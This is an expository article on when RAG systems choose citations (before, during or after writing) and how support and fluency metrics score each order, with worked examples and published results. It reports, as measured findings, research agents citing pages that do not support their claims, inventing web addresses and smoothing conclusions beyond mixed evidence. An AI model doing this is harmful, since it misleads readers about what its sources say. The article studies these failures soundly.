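# Citation-first and answer-first generation: how the order of citing and writing affects attribution and fluency

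## Sources, answers and the point at which a citation is chosen

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Given only a question, it answers from what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters. In grounded generation, the model instead bases its text on particular documents. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes summarization and question answering as the usual tasks, with documents that come from either the user or a search. When they come from a search, the method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever picks passages that look relevant to the question, and the model receives them in its prompt along with the question.

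As Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in their survey, *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, RAG does not produce citations by itself. The model receives passages and writes an answer, but nothing in the output records which passage supports which sentence. A citation provides that record by linking a piece of the answer to a document, a paragraph or a span, which is a stretch of text that can be as short as a few words. The citation supports its claim if the cited text, read alone, establishes the claim.

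### Right answer, wrong citation

A model can answer a question correctly and still cite the wrong evidence. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models questions about PDF documents and required them to mark the region of the page that held their evidence. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers, but 59.0 when an answer counted only if the marked region was also right. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 85.9 and 17.5. The answer score gives partial credit, so the gap between the two scores is not exactly the share of answers with wrong citations. Memory probably explains little of the gap, because the team had removed every question that a test model could answer without the document. Many of the models seem to have found the fact in the document and then marked the wrong region.

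Part of the reason may be that a model predicts a citation marker as it does any other text, and a sentence reads equally well with the wrong number after it. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) suspect that models learn during pre-training to treat bracketed numbers as generic placeholders, only loosely tied to the documents they refer to.

A quick look at the source doesn't always catch the problem either. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) followed the links in reports by research agents, which are systems that search the web and write up what they find. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but the page supported the cited claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. Other links lead nowhere because the web address is made up. *Detecting and Correcting Reference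 Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports rates of made-up addresses of 10.7% for two such agents and 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors in this kind of report into four types. A sentence may have no basis in what the agent read, rest on notes that had lost their sources, carry no citation, or cite only some of the sources it needs. In one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that assembles the final report introduced 84.7% of the errors found there. Only about 31% of that agent's errors were inventions, and the rest were citation mistakes in text faithful to its input.

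A conclusion can also overstate the evidence it cites, which a yes-or-no check tends to miss. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined conclusions that agents draw from many sources at once. They looked for cases where some of the cited evidence backs the conclusion, but the evidence as a whole is more mixed or narrower than the wording suggests. At least 22% of the conclusions had this fault to a material degree for each of seven systems on each of four datasets.

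These studies show why the timing of citation deserves attention, but none of them varies when the system chooses its citations, so they don't show which order is best.

### One question, three orders

Take an invented case. A reader asks: "Why did the Ansley ferry stop running, and when did it return?" Two passages are available.

- Passage A, a notice from the harbour authority: "Crossings are suspended from 4 March 2019. Divers have found cracks in the supports of the pier."
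- Passage B, from a local newspaper: "The ferry sailed again in May 2021, two years after the harbour authority declared the pier unsafe. Fares have gone up by a third."

In citation-first generation, the system chooses the supporting passages before it writes the text. In inline citation, it produces text and markers in one pass, placing each marker just before or just after its claim. In answer-first generation, it finalizes the text before it starts searching for citations. An answer-first system may write with or without access to the passages, and these two cases differ enough to need separate rows.

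| Order | Steps | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Citation-first | The model marks the suspension date and the cracks in A, and "sailed again in May 2021" in B. It then writes from the marked spans. | The ferry stopped in March 2019 after divers found cracks in the pier's supports (A), and it sailed again in May 2021 (B). |
| Inline | The model reads A and B and writes a sentence, a marker, a sentence, a marker. | Cracks in the pier's supports stopped the ferry in March 2019 (A). It returned in May 2021 (B). |
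| Answer-first, from the documents | The model reads A and B and writes the whole answer without markers. A second step adds them. | The ferry stopped in March 2019 because the supports of its pier had cracked (A). It returned in May 2021, after repairs (B). |
| Answer-first, closed-book | The model writes from memory, without A or B. A second step looks for the nearest passage to each sentence. | Storm damage to the pier stopped the ferry in 2019 (A). It returned in 2021 (B). |

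The last two outputs contain planted errors. The repairs are a sensible guess and make the sentence read better, but Passage B does not mention them, so the citation does not support them. The closed-book answer assumes a model that was trained on text containing the story. Passage A is clearly the closest match for that answer's first sentence, with the same pier and the same year, but it does not support the sentence because it does not mention a storm. A storm may in fact have cracked the pier, but the citation would be bad even if the sentence were true. Either error could also occur under another order (an inline writer can add "after repairs" just as easily), so the table illustrates the procedures and is not evidence of their error rates.

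Real citation-first systems are more elaborate than the one in the top row. Slobodkin and colleagues' system works in three steps. The model first copies relevant spans from the documents. It then groups them into ordered clusters, one for each sentence it will write. Finally, it writes the sentences one at a time, using each sentence's cluster and the sentences already written. Each cluster serves as the citation for its sentence, so the system doesn't need a separate citing step.

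### Why the order should not matter, and why it does

Let x be the question together with any instructions, D the set of documents, y the text of the answer, and c the citations: which spans or passages the system cites, and for which sentences. Write p(c, y | x, D) for the probability that a system, given x and D, ends up with exactly this answer and exactly these citations. The product rule of probability splits it in two ways:

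p(c, y | x, D) = p(c | x, D) · p(y | x, D, c) = p(y | x, D) · p(c | x, D, y)

The middle expression describes citation-first generation, in which the model chooses c from the question and the documents, then writes y given c. The right-hand expression describes answer-first generation, in which the model writes y, then chooses c given y. Inline citation is a third way to factor the same probability. Yu and colleagues represent a cited response as an alternating series of sentences and citation markers, s₀, c₀, s₁, c₁ and so on, whose probability is the product of each item's probability given everything before it.

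All of these are equal by definition. A model that sampled from one consistent joint distribution would therefore produce the same mix of outputs in any order. Suppose that the ferry model can explain the closure in two ways, "the supports had cracked" or "the pier was unsafe", and can cite A or B for it. Over 100 runs its joint distribution gives these counts:

| | Cites A | Cites B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
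| "Cracked" | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| "Unsafe" | 4 | 42 | 46 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The plainly bad pair is "cracked" with B, since B has nothing about cracks. If the model chooses the citation first, it picks B in 60 runs and then writes "cracked" in 30% of them, which makes 18 bad citations. If it writes first, it produces "cracked" in 54 runs and then cites B in a third of them, which also makes 18. The counts match for every other pair of answer and source too, so any average score computed from the outputs, whether for support or for fluency, is the same in both orders.

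This equality holds for sampling. A system that takes the most likely option at each step can give different results in the two orders, even with a perfect joint distribution. In this example, the citation-first version would choose B and then "unsafe", while the answer-first version would choose "cracked" and then A.

With sampling, order can matter only if something in the system departs from the single consistent distribution. One cause is that trained models are imperfect. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove that a sequence has the same probability whatever order its tokens (the word-pieces a model works with) are predicted in. To test whether this holds in trained models, they trained 27 small GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers, some reading the tokens forwards, some backwards and some in a fixed scrambled order. The forward and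 backward models gave almost the same results, with a correlation above 0.99 in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The forward models were still slightly but consistently better, and the gap grew with model size. The scrambled models were far worse. These results show that learned probabilities can depend on order even though, mathematically, they should not. They can't be used to predict the effects of citation order, because the experiment reordered single tokens in small models, whereas citation-first generation moves whole blocks and leaves each block in its normal order.

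Luo and colleagues add that a model trained in one order does not explicitly hold the conditional probabilities for another. A model trained to answer and then cite, for example, would have to sum p(c, y | x, D) over every answer y it might write in order to choose c exactly as the joint distribution requires before any text exists. Computing that sum is infeasible, so a real system instead makes a separate guess about which spans will be useful.

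Order can also matter because the guess usually comes from a step that is built differently. Slobodkin and colleagues gave each step its own prompt and worked examples, or in another version fine-tuned models for the separate steps. Steps built this way need not agree on one joint distribution. If such a system outperforms an inline one, the cause may be the order, or it may be the extra training and smaller subtasks.

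Finally, one of the steps may run without the full documents. Their formula for the next sentence, p(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁…sᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁), conditions on the sentences so far, s₁…sᵢ, and the next cluster of spans, Cᵢ₊₁, but not on the documents, D. In the prompted version, the model does see the documents with the chosen spans highlighted, but each document stops at its last highlight. A closed-book draft goes further by replacing p(y | x, D) with p(y | x), so the documents have no influence on the wording.

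### When the evidence arrives and when the system cites it

It is easy to confuse when a system retrieves sources with when it cites them. A system that retrieves after writing must also cite after writing, because it has nothing to cite earlier. But a system that retrieves before writing can cite in any of the three orders, so knowing that it retrieves first doesn't tell us when it chooses its citations.

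The largest map of the field follows retrieval. Schreieder and colleagues searched nine literature databases in February 2025 and kept 134 papers on generating text with references to evidence. They found 25 papers on parametric attribution, in which the model names sources from memory, and divided the remaining approaches by how the evidence reaches the model:

| Category in the survey | How the evidence arrives | Papers |
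|---|---|---|
| Post-retrieval | A search before writing | 73 |
| In-context | The user supplies it | 25 |
| Post-generation | A search after a draft exists | 22 |
| In-generation | Searches during writing | 5 |

These counts do not show how many systems cite before writing and how many cite afterward. The survey classes *Attribute First, then Generate* as in-context because its documents are given, not because it selects spans before writing. It classes MIRAGE, which traces a finished answer back to its sources through signals inside the model, as post-retrieval, though MIRAGE is answer-first by the definitions above. The survey concedes that PURR, which retrieves evidence for an existing statement and then edits the statement, could be classed as either post-retrieval or post-generation. Answer-first methods must therefore be more common than the figure of 22 suggests, and the survey gives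 no way to tell how common citation-first methods are. Its finding that 62% of the papers use in-line citations does not help either, because it describes only where markers appear, and an answer-first system can put them in the same places.

### Two things called "post-hoc"

Answer-first citation is usually called "post-hoc", a term that covers both of the bottom rows of the ferry table. Either the model drafts from memory and the system finds sources later, or the model writes from the documents and a later step adds the citations.

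*MegaMem* (2026), a retrieval system for very large collections of text, is a clear example of writing from the documents. Its answer model receives a limited set of passages and is instructed to use only those. Once the answer is final, a separate module identifies which documents directly support it and drops the others from the reported list. The module cannot add evidence or change the answer, so answer quality stays the same, while the average number of reported documents falls from 5.00 to 2.31.

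The standard reference for the closed-book kind is *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the ALCE benchmark. Gao and colleagues had an early ChatGPT model answer ambiguous factual questions in two ways. The model either read five passages and cited them inline, or answered from memory, after which a retriever matched each sentence to the nearest of 100 passages. In an automatic check, citations fully supported 73.6% of sentences in the inline answers and 26.7% in the closed-book answers. Correctness scores were close, at 40.4 for inline and 38.3 for closed-book. On a set of "how" and "why" questions, the closed-book answers scored higher on correctness (18.6 against 12.0), but their citations fully supported only 15.5% of sentences, against 51.1% for the inline answers. Gao and colleagues read the outputs and found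 that closed-book text was often correct but unlike any retrieved passage, which made it hard to match with a citation.

The gap between 73.6 and 26.7 can't be attributed to the timing of citation alone, because other things changed too. Only the inline writer had seen passages before answering. A language model chose the inline citations from five passages, while a similarity search chose the closed-book citations from 100. A test of order alone would have the same model write from the same five passages without citation markers and then add the markers itself. The team also used similarity search to add citations to answers from FiD, an older fine-tuned model that does read passages. These also scored below the large models' results, but the model writing the answers was also different.

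Comparisons that pool several meanings of "post-hoc" are even harder to interpret. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) defines post-hoc citation as adding or verifying citations after drafting. In its experiments, this means attaching citations to a draft answer on some datasets, and to a fixed statement that no model had to write on another. The paper also classes CiteFix, which corrects citations already in an answer, as a post-hoc method. It has no separate category for citation-first generation. Yu and colleagues use "post-hoc" to mean tracing a finished response to its sources through the model's hidden states or attention patterns.

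Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Attribute or Abstain*, avoid much of this problem by using single documents that fit whole into the prompt. They consider retrieval a confounder in earlier comparisons, and here it is optional. In their "post-hoc" arrangement, the model reads the full document and answers, and evidence for the answer is found afterwards. In "citation", the model reads the same document and gives the answer and evidence together. "Retrieve-then-read" selects the evidence first and shows the model only that, which makes it a plain form of citation-first. They also test the first two arrangements on shortened documents, which separates the effect of an early search from the effect of late citing. Post-hoc and citation still differ in more than timing, because a retriever picks the evidence in the former and the language model picks it in the latter.

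## How support, word overlap, similarity and fluency are measured

Citation-first and answer-first systems both produce a text and links from it to its sources, and researchers score the two separately. They usually score the text by comparing it with a reference, which is an answer or summary prepared in advance for the same task. They score the links by checking whether the cited passages support the sentences attached to them. Programs now produce most of these scores because paying people to read thousands of answers is expensive. Each program has biases, and some of these biases favour one order of citing and writing over the other.

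### Shared words: ROUGE-L and METEOR

ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS) of an output and its reference: the longest list of words that appears in both in the same order, gaps allowed. Let the reference have m words, x₁ to xₘ, and the output n words, y₁ to yₙ. Write L(i, j) for the length of the LCS of the first i reference words and the first j output words, with L = 0 when either i or j is 0. Then:

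L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1 if xᵢ = yⱼ; otherwise the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1)

The last entry, L(m, n), is the LCS, and it gives three numbers:

R = LCS / m, P = LCS / n, F = (1 + β²) · R · P / (R + β² · P)

R is the share of the reference that the output recovers, P is the share of the output that matches the reference, and β sets how much R counts relative to P. With β = 1, F simplifies to 2 · LCS / (m + n). Papers usually report F multiplied by 100.

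Suppose the reference for one part of the ferry answer is "Divers found cracks in the supports of the pier", which has nine words. Here are four possible outputs, scored with β = 1:

| Output | Words | LCS | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from Passage A: "Divers have found cracks in the supports of the pier." | 10 | 9 | 94.7 |
| Paraphrased: "Divers saw that the columns holding up the pier had cracked." | 11 | 4 | 40.0 |
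| False: "Divers found no cracks in the supports of the pier." | 10 | 9 | 94.7 |
| Clipped: "Divers found cracks in supports of pier." | 7 | 7 | 87.5 |

ROUGE-L measures how closely a sentence matches one particular wording, not whether it is true or fluent. It gives the copied sentence and its denial the same score. The accurate paraphrase scores less than half as much as the clipped version, even though the paraphrase reads better.

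The score therefore depends heavily on who wrote the reference. If its author stayed close to the sources, a system that copies from the sources will score well. For question answering, Slobodkin and colleagues took their references from language-model responses that people had rated as verifiable, so a high score there means that an output resembles another machine-written answer with citations.

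METEOR also matches words that share a stem or that a dictionary lists as synonyms. It gives more weight to recall than to precision, and it lowers the score when the matched words are scattered instead of forming long runs. The paraphrase above gains a match for "cracked", but "columns" helps only if the dictionary pairs it with "supports". The false sentence still contains every word of the reference in almost unbroken order, so METEOR also gives it a high score.

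Gao and colleagues avoided ROUGE for their "how" and "why" questions because it tracks correctness poorly. They had an older GPT model write three short claims for each question, then counted how many of the claims the output implied. For ambiguous factual questions, they counted how many of the known short answers appeared word for word in the output. Neither method checks the rest of the answer for errors.

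### Similar meaning: BERTScore and BLEURT

BERTScore compares vectors instead of matching words, so "columns" gets partial credit against "supports". A language model assigns each word-piece in both texts a vector that depends on the words around it. BERTScore then pairs each piece of the output with the most similar piece of the reference, and vice versa. Averaging the similarities over the output gives precision, averaging over the reference gives recall, and the reported score is usually their harmonic mean. BLEURT uses a language model trained on human ratings, which takes the output and the reference together as input and predicts one rating for the pair.

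BERTScore values fall in a narrow range, so differences between systems may look smaller than they are. Across the seven systems that Slobodkin and colleagues compared on summarization, BERTScore ranged only from 84.9 to 86.1, while ROUGE-L ranged from 16.5 to 20.3. Texts can also score as similar when they contradict each other. "Divers found no cracks" describes the same divers and pier as the reference, and because BERTScore averages over word-pieces, it will probably stay high even though "no" reverses the meaning.

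### Fluency: MAUVE and human raters

MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of reference texts, so it cannot score a single answer. A language model turns each text into a vector, and a program groups the vectors into clusters. The program then compares how the generated and reference texts are distributed across the clusters. Identical distributions get the maximum score, usually written as 100.

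MAUVE measures typicality, so readable text can score low. Gao and colleagues warn that it is sensitive to length and style, and they use it mainly as a sanity check. In one of their tests, a system that returned the top retrieved passage as its answer got a low MAUVE score because the passages were much longer than human answers, so the score doesn't imply that the passages read badly.

In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin and colleagues used human raters to judge fluency, explaining that no reliable automatic metric existed. A year later, *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the earlier paper, used MAUVE. The human raters' average scores all fell between 4.7 and 4.9 on a five-point scale, which leaves little room to tell systems apart. The MAUVE scores in *LAQuer* range from 59.8 to 96.7, but differences in length or format could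 explain that gap as easily as better prose could.

### Support: AIS and AutoAIS

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definition of support, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A system supplies a statement s and some parts P of a body of text. The statement is attributable to P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". The test doesn't check whether the source is correct, so a faithful report of a mistaken source passes.

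The statement also has to make sense alone. Raters can't judge "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and what time is meant, so Rashkin and colleagues have them judge the full meaning in context, which is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that gives his date of birth and the album's release date supports this, because the hearer is allowed to do the arithmetic. It is harder to judge whether the running times of three films support a total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, because the rater has to know that those three films are the trilogy.

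Filling in the context can change a score substantially. When Hirsch and colleagues scored citation-first summaries, the cited spans supported 80.3% of the facts as the summaries worded them, but the same spans supported only 58.0% once pronouns and other references in those summaries were spelled out. Passage A in the ferry example has this weakness too, because it never names the Ansley ferry.

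AutoAIS makes the judgment with an entailment classifier, a model that takes a premise and a hypothesis and outputs 1 if the premise establishes the hypothesis and 0 if not. A common choice is TRUE, which Gao and colleagues describe as a T5 language model with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on several sets of entailment examples. The unit of scoring varies. Slobodkin and colleagues average over sentences, while Hirsch and colleagues draw ten facts from each output and average over them. If a sentence contains three facts and the source lacks one of them, the sentence scores 0 when judged as a whole and two thirds when judged fact by fact, so AutoAIS figures from different papers may not be comparable.

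### Citation precision and recall in ALCE

*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) describes ALCE recall as the percentage of sentences whose cited passages entail them, which makes it close to AutoAIS. It describes ALCE precision as the percentage of citations that help support their sentence.

The formal version uses the entailment classifier, φ(premise, hypothesis). Let sentence sᵢ cite the set of passages Cᵢ.

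- **Recall** is 1 for sᵢ if Cᵢ is not empty and φ(all of Cᵢ joined together, sᵢ) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation c is **irrelevant** if it doesn't support the sentence alone, φ(c, sᵢ) = 0, and the remaining citations manage without it, φ(Cᵢ without c, sᵢ) = 1.
- **Precision** is 1 for c if sᵢ has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

Recall is then averaged over sentences, and precision over citations. Take a three-sentence ferry answer in which the first sentence has a superfluous citation and the last has none:

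| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Divers found cracks in the supports of the pier." | A, B | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| "The ferry was out of service from March 2019 to May 2021." | A, B | 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |
| "Fares have since gone up by a third." | none | 0 | – |

Passage A is enough to support the first sentence, and passage B contains nothing about cracks, so B counts as an irrelevant citation. The second sentence needs A for the start date and B for the end date. Neither passage supports it alone, but removing either one leaves it unsupported, so both citations count as good. B supports the third sentence, but that sentence still scores 0 because it cites nothing. Recall is 2/3, or 66.7, and precision is 3/4, or 75.0. Many papers combine the two into citation F1, their harmonic mean, which is 70.6 here.

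Precision depends on the wording of the answer as well as the choice of citations. Suppose the second sentence ended with "while workers repaired the pier". Neither passage mentions repairs, so the sentence's recall drops to 0 and both of its citations count as imprecise. Recall for the answer falls to 33.3 and precision to 25.0, although the citations haven't changed. A low precision score may therefore reflect loose writing, and if a comparison of two orders reports only precision, readers can't tell this from bad citing.

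### The same answer under other rules

Human assessors judged support in two 2025 tracks of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards agency NIST. Both tracks graded support as full, partial or none, but they turned the grades into scores very differently.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a weighted scheme in which full support counts 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Assessors look only at the first document that a sentence cites. Weighted precision divides the total score by the number of judged citations, and weighted recall divides it by the number of sentences, so an uncited sentence lowers only recall.

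The RAGTIME track, which covers reports drawn from news in several languages, is far stricter. It counts a sentence only if each cited document fully supports it on its own, because a "partial" grade doesn't record which part of the sentence lacks support (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*).

The original three-sentence answer, with A listed first in both pairs of citations, scores as follows:

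| Scheme | Precision | Share of sentences supported |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 75.0 | 66.7 |
| TREC RAG track | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| TREC RAGTIME track | not used | 0.0 |

The RAG track's rule misses the superfluous citation to B in the first sentence, because it comes second, and gives the second sentence half credit because A covers only half of it. Under the RAGTIME rule both cited sentences fail, the first because B is unnecessary and the second because it combines two sources. The RAGTIME rule therefore penalizes writers who merge evidence from several documents into one sentence, which the clusters in *Attribute First, then Generate* encourage.

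### Easy ways to a high support score

**Citing more text** can raise the support score without any change to the writing, because a whole article is more likely than a single sentence to contain what a claim needs. Hirsch and colleagues took summaries that a model had written without citations and treated all of the source documents as the citation, about 1,680 content words on average. These supported 84.5% of the spelled-out facts, as measured by AutoAIS. A language model then narrowed the citation for each fact to about 32 content words, and the score fell to 49.7%. When people judged a sample of 20, it fell from 91.5% to 39.0%. Some of the drop occurred because the narrowing model sometimes picked the wrong words. But the summaries hadn't changed, and scores fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons of this kind across both tasks.

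Slobodkin and colleagues found that AutoAIS rose when they widened their cited spans to full sentences. Of 109 sentences that their human raters had marked unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the cited span or the one next to it. Comparing a citation-first system that cites short spans with an inline system that cites whole documents therefore favors the inline system, because its test is easier. The paper reports the length of the cited text and the share of uncited sentences alongside its support scores.

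A sentence always entails itself, so copied sentences are the easiest for a classifier to judge, while it may misjudge a good paraphrase. Gao and colleagues tested a system that returned the top passage and cited it, and another that returned only the passage's first two sentences. Both had almost perfect citation scores. Those scores alone don't reveal the copying, but the benchmark detects the first system through MAUVE and the second through correctness, since two sentences rarely cover the whole question.

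TREC submissions show a similar tension between support and coverage. The RAG track run with the best human-judged support, 0.84, had the lowest coverage of the 20 runs that assessors scored for content, addressing 16% of the points needed to answer the questions. The run with the best coverage, 70%, had a support score of 0.36. In RAGTIME, the short report run with the highest automatic support score, 0.971, covered less than 1% of the wanted facts by automatic scoring. Human assessors scored its support at 0.475 and found none of the wanted facts in it.

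Deleting the unnecessary citation B from the first sentence of the ferry answer raises precision from 75.0 to 100 and F1 from 70.6 to 80.0. Recall stays at 66.7, and the change doesn't help a reader check the sentence about fares. Deleting that sentence as well raises all three scores to 100 and shortens the answer.

Published results show the same pattern. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a "Refine" step raised the ALCE precision of four fine-tuned models by 12 to 15 points, while recall changed by at most about one point and stayed near 48. About half of the sentences still lacked full support, but F1 rose by four to seven points, which looks like a general improvement.

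F1 can also stay almost the same when precision and recall move in opposite directions. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B wrote answers with citations, then researchers removed the citations and had a small add-on model choose new ones. F1 barely changed, from 59.7 to 59.8, but precision rose from 58.1 to 65.9 and recall fell from 61.4 to 54.8. This is an improvement if the reader minds useless citations more than missing ones.

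### How far to trust the scorers

Gao and colleagues found that their automatic labels agreed with human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. They acknowledge that the method overlooks citations that support only part of a sentence. An error rate of 15% to 22% does little harm if the errors fall evenly on all systems, but the biases above give reason to doubt this, since a system that paraphrases or cites short spans gives the classifier harder cases.

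Newer and larger judges have not removed the problem. In the RAG track, GPT-OSS 120B graded the same runs as the human assessors and gave almost all of them higher scores. Upadhyay and colleagues consider it a reliable substitute for human assessors when ranking whole runs, and the two rankings are similar over the full field. But the model can reverse the order of two individual runs. Human assessors gave gpt41 a weighted recall of 0.54 and hltcoe-gpt5.searcher 0.41, while the model gave them 0.60 and 0.68. Such an error would matter in a study of citation order, which usually compares just two or three systems.

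The RAGTIME results are similar. Lawrie and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of 0.663 between the human and automatic rankings of runs by sentence support. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, so 0.663 means that, ignoring ties, the two rankings disagree on the order of about one pair of runs in six. The human assessors were also much stricter. They gave their top-rated run a support score of 0.643, while the automatic judge, which was built on Llama 3 70B, gave it 0.934.

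Model judges can also be strict. An error in distributing the work left 7,961 of RAGTIME's 25,032 support judgments unmade, so the organizers used GPT-5 Mini to make them. It was so strict that the scores were nearly the same as if every missing judgment had been "not supported". On 1,000 pairs that people had already judged, its precision was 0.815 and its recall 0.814. The organizers had found similar agreement when they rechecked a small sample of the human judgments themselves, so disagreement between people and models probably comes partly from people disagreeing with each other.

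Even a perfect scorer would leave one more source of error, because the same system can cite differently each time it answers. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, recorded the searches of a GPT-5.4 agent, kept everything the model had read fixed, and regenerated only the final answer. They tracked pairs of documents that both supported the same fact, so the model could reasonably cite either. In 120 repeats, whether the answer cited a given document at all changed 15% of the time, and the number of times it cited the document matched in only 61.7%.

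An answer that switches from one good source to another is just as well supported, so these flips are not support errors. The figures also come from one model with an unusually heavy citing style, a median of 29 markers per answer. But they show that a single generation per question can establish little. Selvam and Ghosh measured how a document's layout affects the number of citations it receives, and they estimate that 45% of the variation in that effect from case to case came from randomness in generation. The average over 30 groups of related questions was steady, at 0.54 extra citations the first time and 0.55 the second. Generating each answer several times also helps, because the random part of the variance is divided by the number of repeats. With four generations per condition, it would fall from 45% of the variance to about 17%.

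## The case for selecting sources before writing

When a sentence cites a whole article, a reader who wants to check it has to find the relevant lines first. Slobodkin and colleagues designed their citation-first system to spare readers that search. They argue that a system that selects spans of source text before writing already has its citations, because the spans used to write a sentence are also the evidence for it. A span can be far shorter than a document because it only has to contain the facts for one sentence.

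They define a good citation as a set of spans Cᵢ that together support everything in a sentence sᵢ and include as little else as possible. A whole document usually supports the whole sentence but includes too much other text, while a span of four words may include little else but leave part of the sentence unsupported.

They add that finding such spans after writing is a combinatorial problem, because the system has to look for the right set of snippets for each finished sentence. The number of possible sets does grow quickly, since 300 source sentences form 44,850 pairs. A citation-first system has to choose from the same 300 sentences, but it doesn't yet have to match a fixed wording, so several choices could each lead to a good sentence.

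### From spans to sentences

The prompted version runs on Gemini Pro, a Google model from late 2023. To select content, the model copies spans word for word from the documents, about 200 words in total for a summary and about 100 for an answer. A program then searches the documents for each span and drops any it can't find, so a passage the model made up never becomes a citation.

Next, the program numbers the remaining spans, and the model returns the numbers in ordered groups, with one group for each sentence. The model then writes each sentence in a separate call. The prompt highlights only the current group, includes the sentences written so far, and asks for a next sentence that covers "all and only" the highlighted spans.

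In the ferry example, the plan could be C₁ = {"suspended from 4 March 2019", "found cracks in the supports of the pier"} and C₂ = {"sailed again in May 2021"}. Given this plan, the probability of a two-sentence answer is

p(s₁ | C₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, C₂)

This is the general rule p(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁…sᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁) applied twice. Because the second factor includes s₁, the model can write "It sailed again in May 2021". Without s₁, it would have to name the ferry again and would have no record of whether the answer had already mentioned the closure.

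Slobodkin and colleagues tested how much a model benefits from seeing the sentences it has already written. They kept the plans fixed, removed the earlier sentences from the prompt, and compared the results for 113 sentences from 20 summaries and 20 answers. About 30% of the sentences were more cohesive when the model had seen the earlier ones, 23% because they referred better to people or things already mentioned and 7% because they used better connecting words. The benefit grew as the text went on. In one summary about two actors separating, the version written without the earlier sentences opened all five sentences with both actors' full names and reported their request for privacy twice.

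The chain-of-thought variant combines planning and writing in one call. The model groups the spans, drafts a sentence for each group, and then writes a final version that joins the drafts more smoothly. Each final sentence keeps the spans of its draft.

The team also fine-tuned PRIMERA, a 447-million-parameter model built to summarize multiple documents, for each step. During selection, the software assigns a score of minus infinity to any word sequence that doesn't occur in the documents, so the model can only copy from them. In a "joint" variant, one model selects and groups the spans in a single step.

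The fine-tuned writer receives only the current spans and the text written so far. The prompted writer also receives the text around the highlights, so it can use a detail that the citation doesn't include.

### Shorter citations and quicker checks

The main comparison is with the inline prompt from the ALCE benchmark, which has the same Gemini model write and cite in one pass. It cites whole documents. The test sets are small, with 65 sets of news articles to summarize and 45 questions to answer. The results for summarization were:

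| System | ROUGE-L | AutoAIS | Cited tokens per sentence | Uncited sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no citations | 19.0 | – | – | – |
| Gemini, ALCE prompt | 20.3 | 88.7 | 843.6 | 3.4% |
| Gemini, citation-first, step by step | 16.7 | 79.5 | 92.7 | 0.0% |
| Gemini, citation-first, chain of thought | 19.5 | 72.8 | 75.3 | 1.5% |
| PRIMERA, no citations | 19.9 | – | – | – |
| PRIMERA, citation-first | 16.5 | 64.4 | 33.1 | 0.0% |
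| PRIMERA, citation-first, joint | 18.0 | 48.9 | 57.1 | 0.0% |

For question answering they were:

| System | ROUGE-L | AutoAIS | Cited tokens per sentence | Uncited sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no citations | 33.1 | – | – | – |
| Gemini, ALCE prompt | 35.2 | 49.8 | 2153.3 | 26.9% |
| Gemini, citation-first, step by step | 35.8 | 78.7 | 65.2 | 0.0% |
| Gemini, citation-first, chain of thought | 38.6 | 89.3 | 48.2 | 0.0% |
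| PRIMERA, no citations | 32.2 | – | – | – |
| PRIMERA, citation-first | 24.7 | 52.7 | 20.9 | 0.0% |
| PRIMERA, citation-first, joint | 27.0 | 44.9 | 33.1 | 0.0% |

Human raters then judged the ALCE outputs and those of the chain-of-thought variant, which the team picked because it had the best balance of automatic scores:

| Task and system | Fluency (1–5) | Helpfulness (1–5) | Supported sentences | Checking time |
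|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, ALCE prompt | 4.7 | – | 89.3% | 47 s |
| Summarization, citation-first | 4.9 | – | 79.9% | 22 s |
| Questions, ALCE prompt | 4.9 | 4.7 | 87.6% | 59 s |
| Questions, citation-first | 4.9 | 4.5 | 94.4% | 35 s |

The paper describes the chain-of-thought citations as 45 times shorter than ALCE's on average. That figure fits question answering (2153.3 against 48.2, a factor of 44.7), but in summarization the citations were only 11 times shorter (843.6 against 75.3). Much of this difference arises because ALCE's citations covered far more text in question answering.

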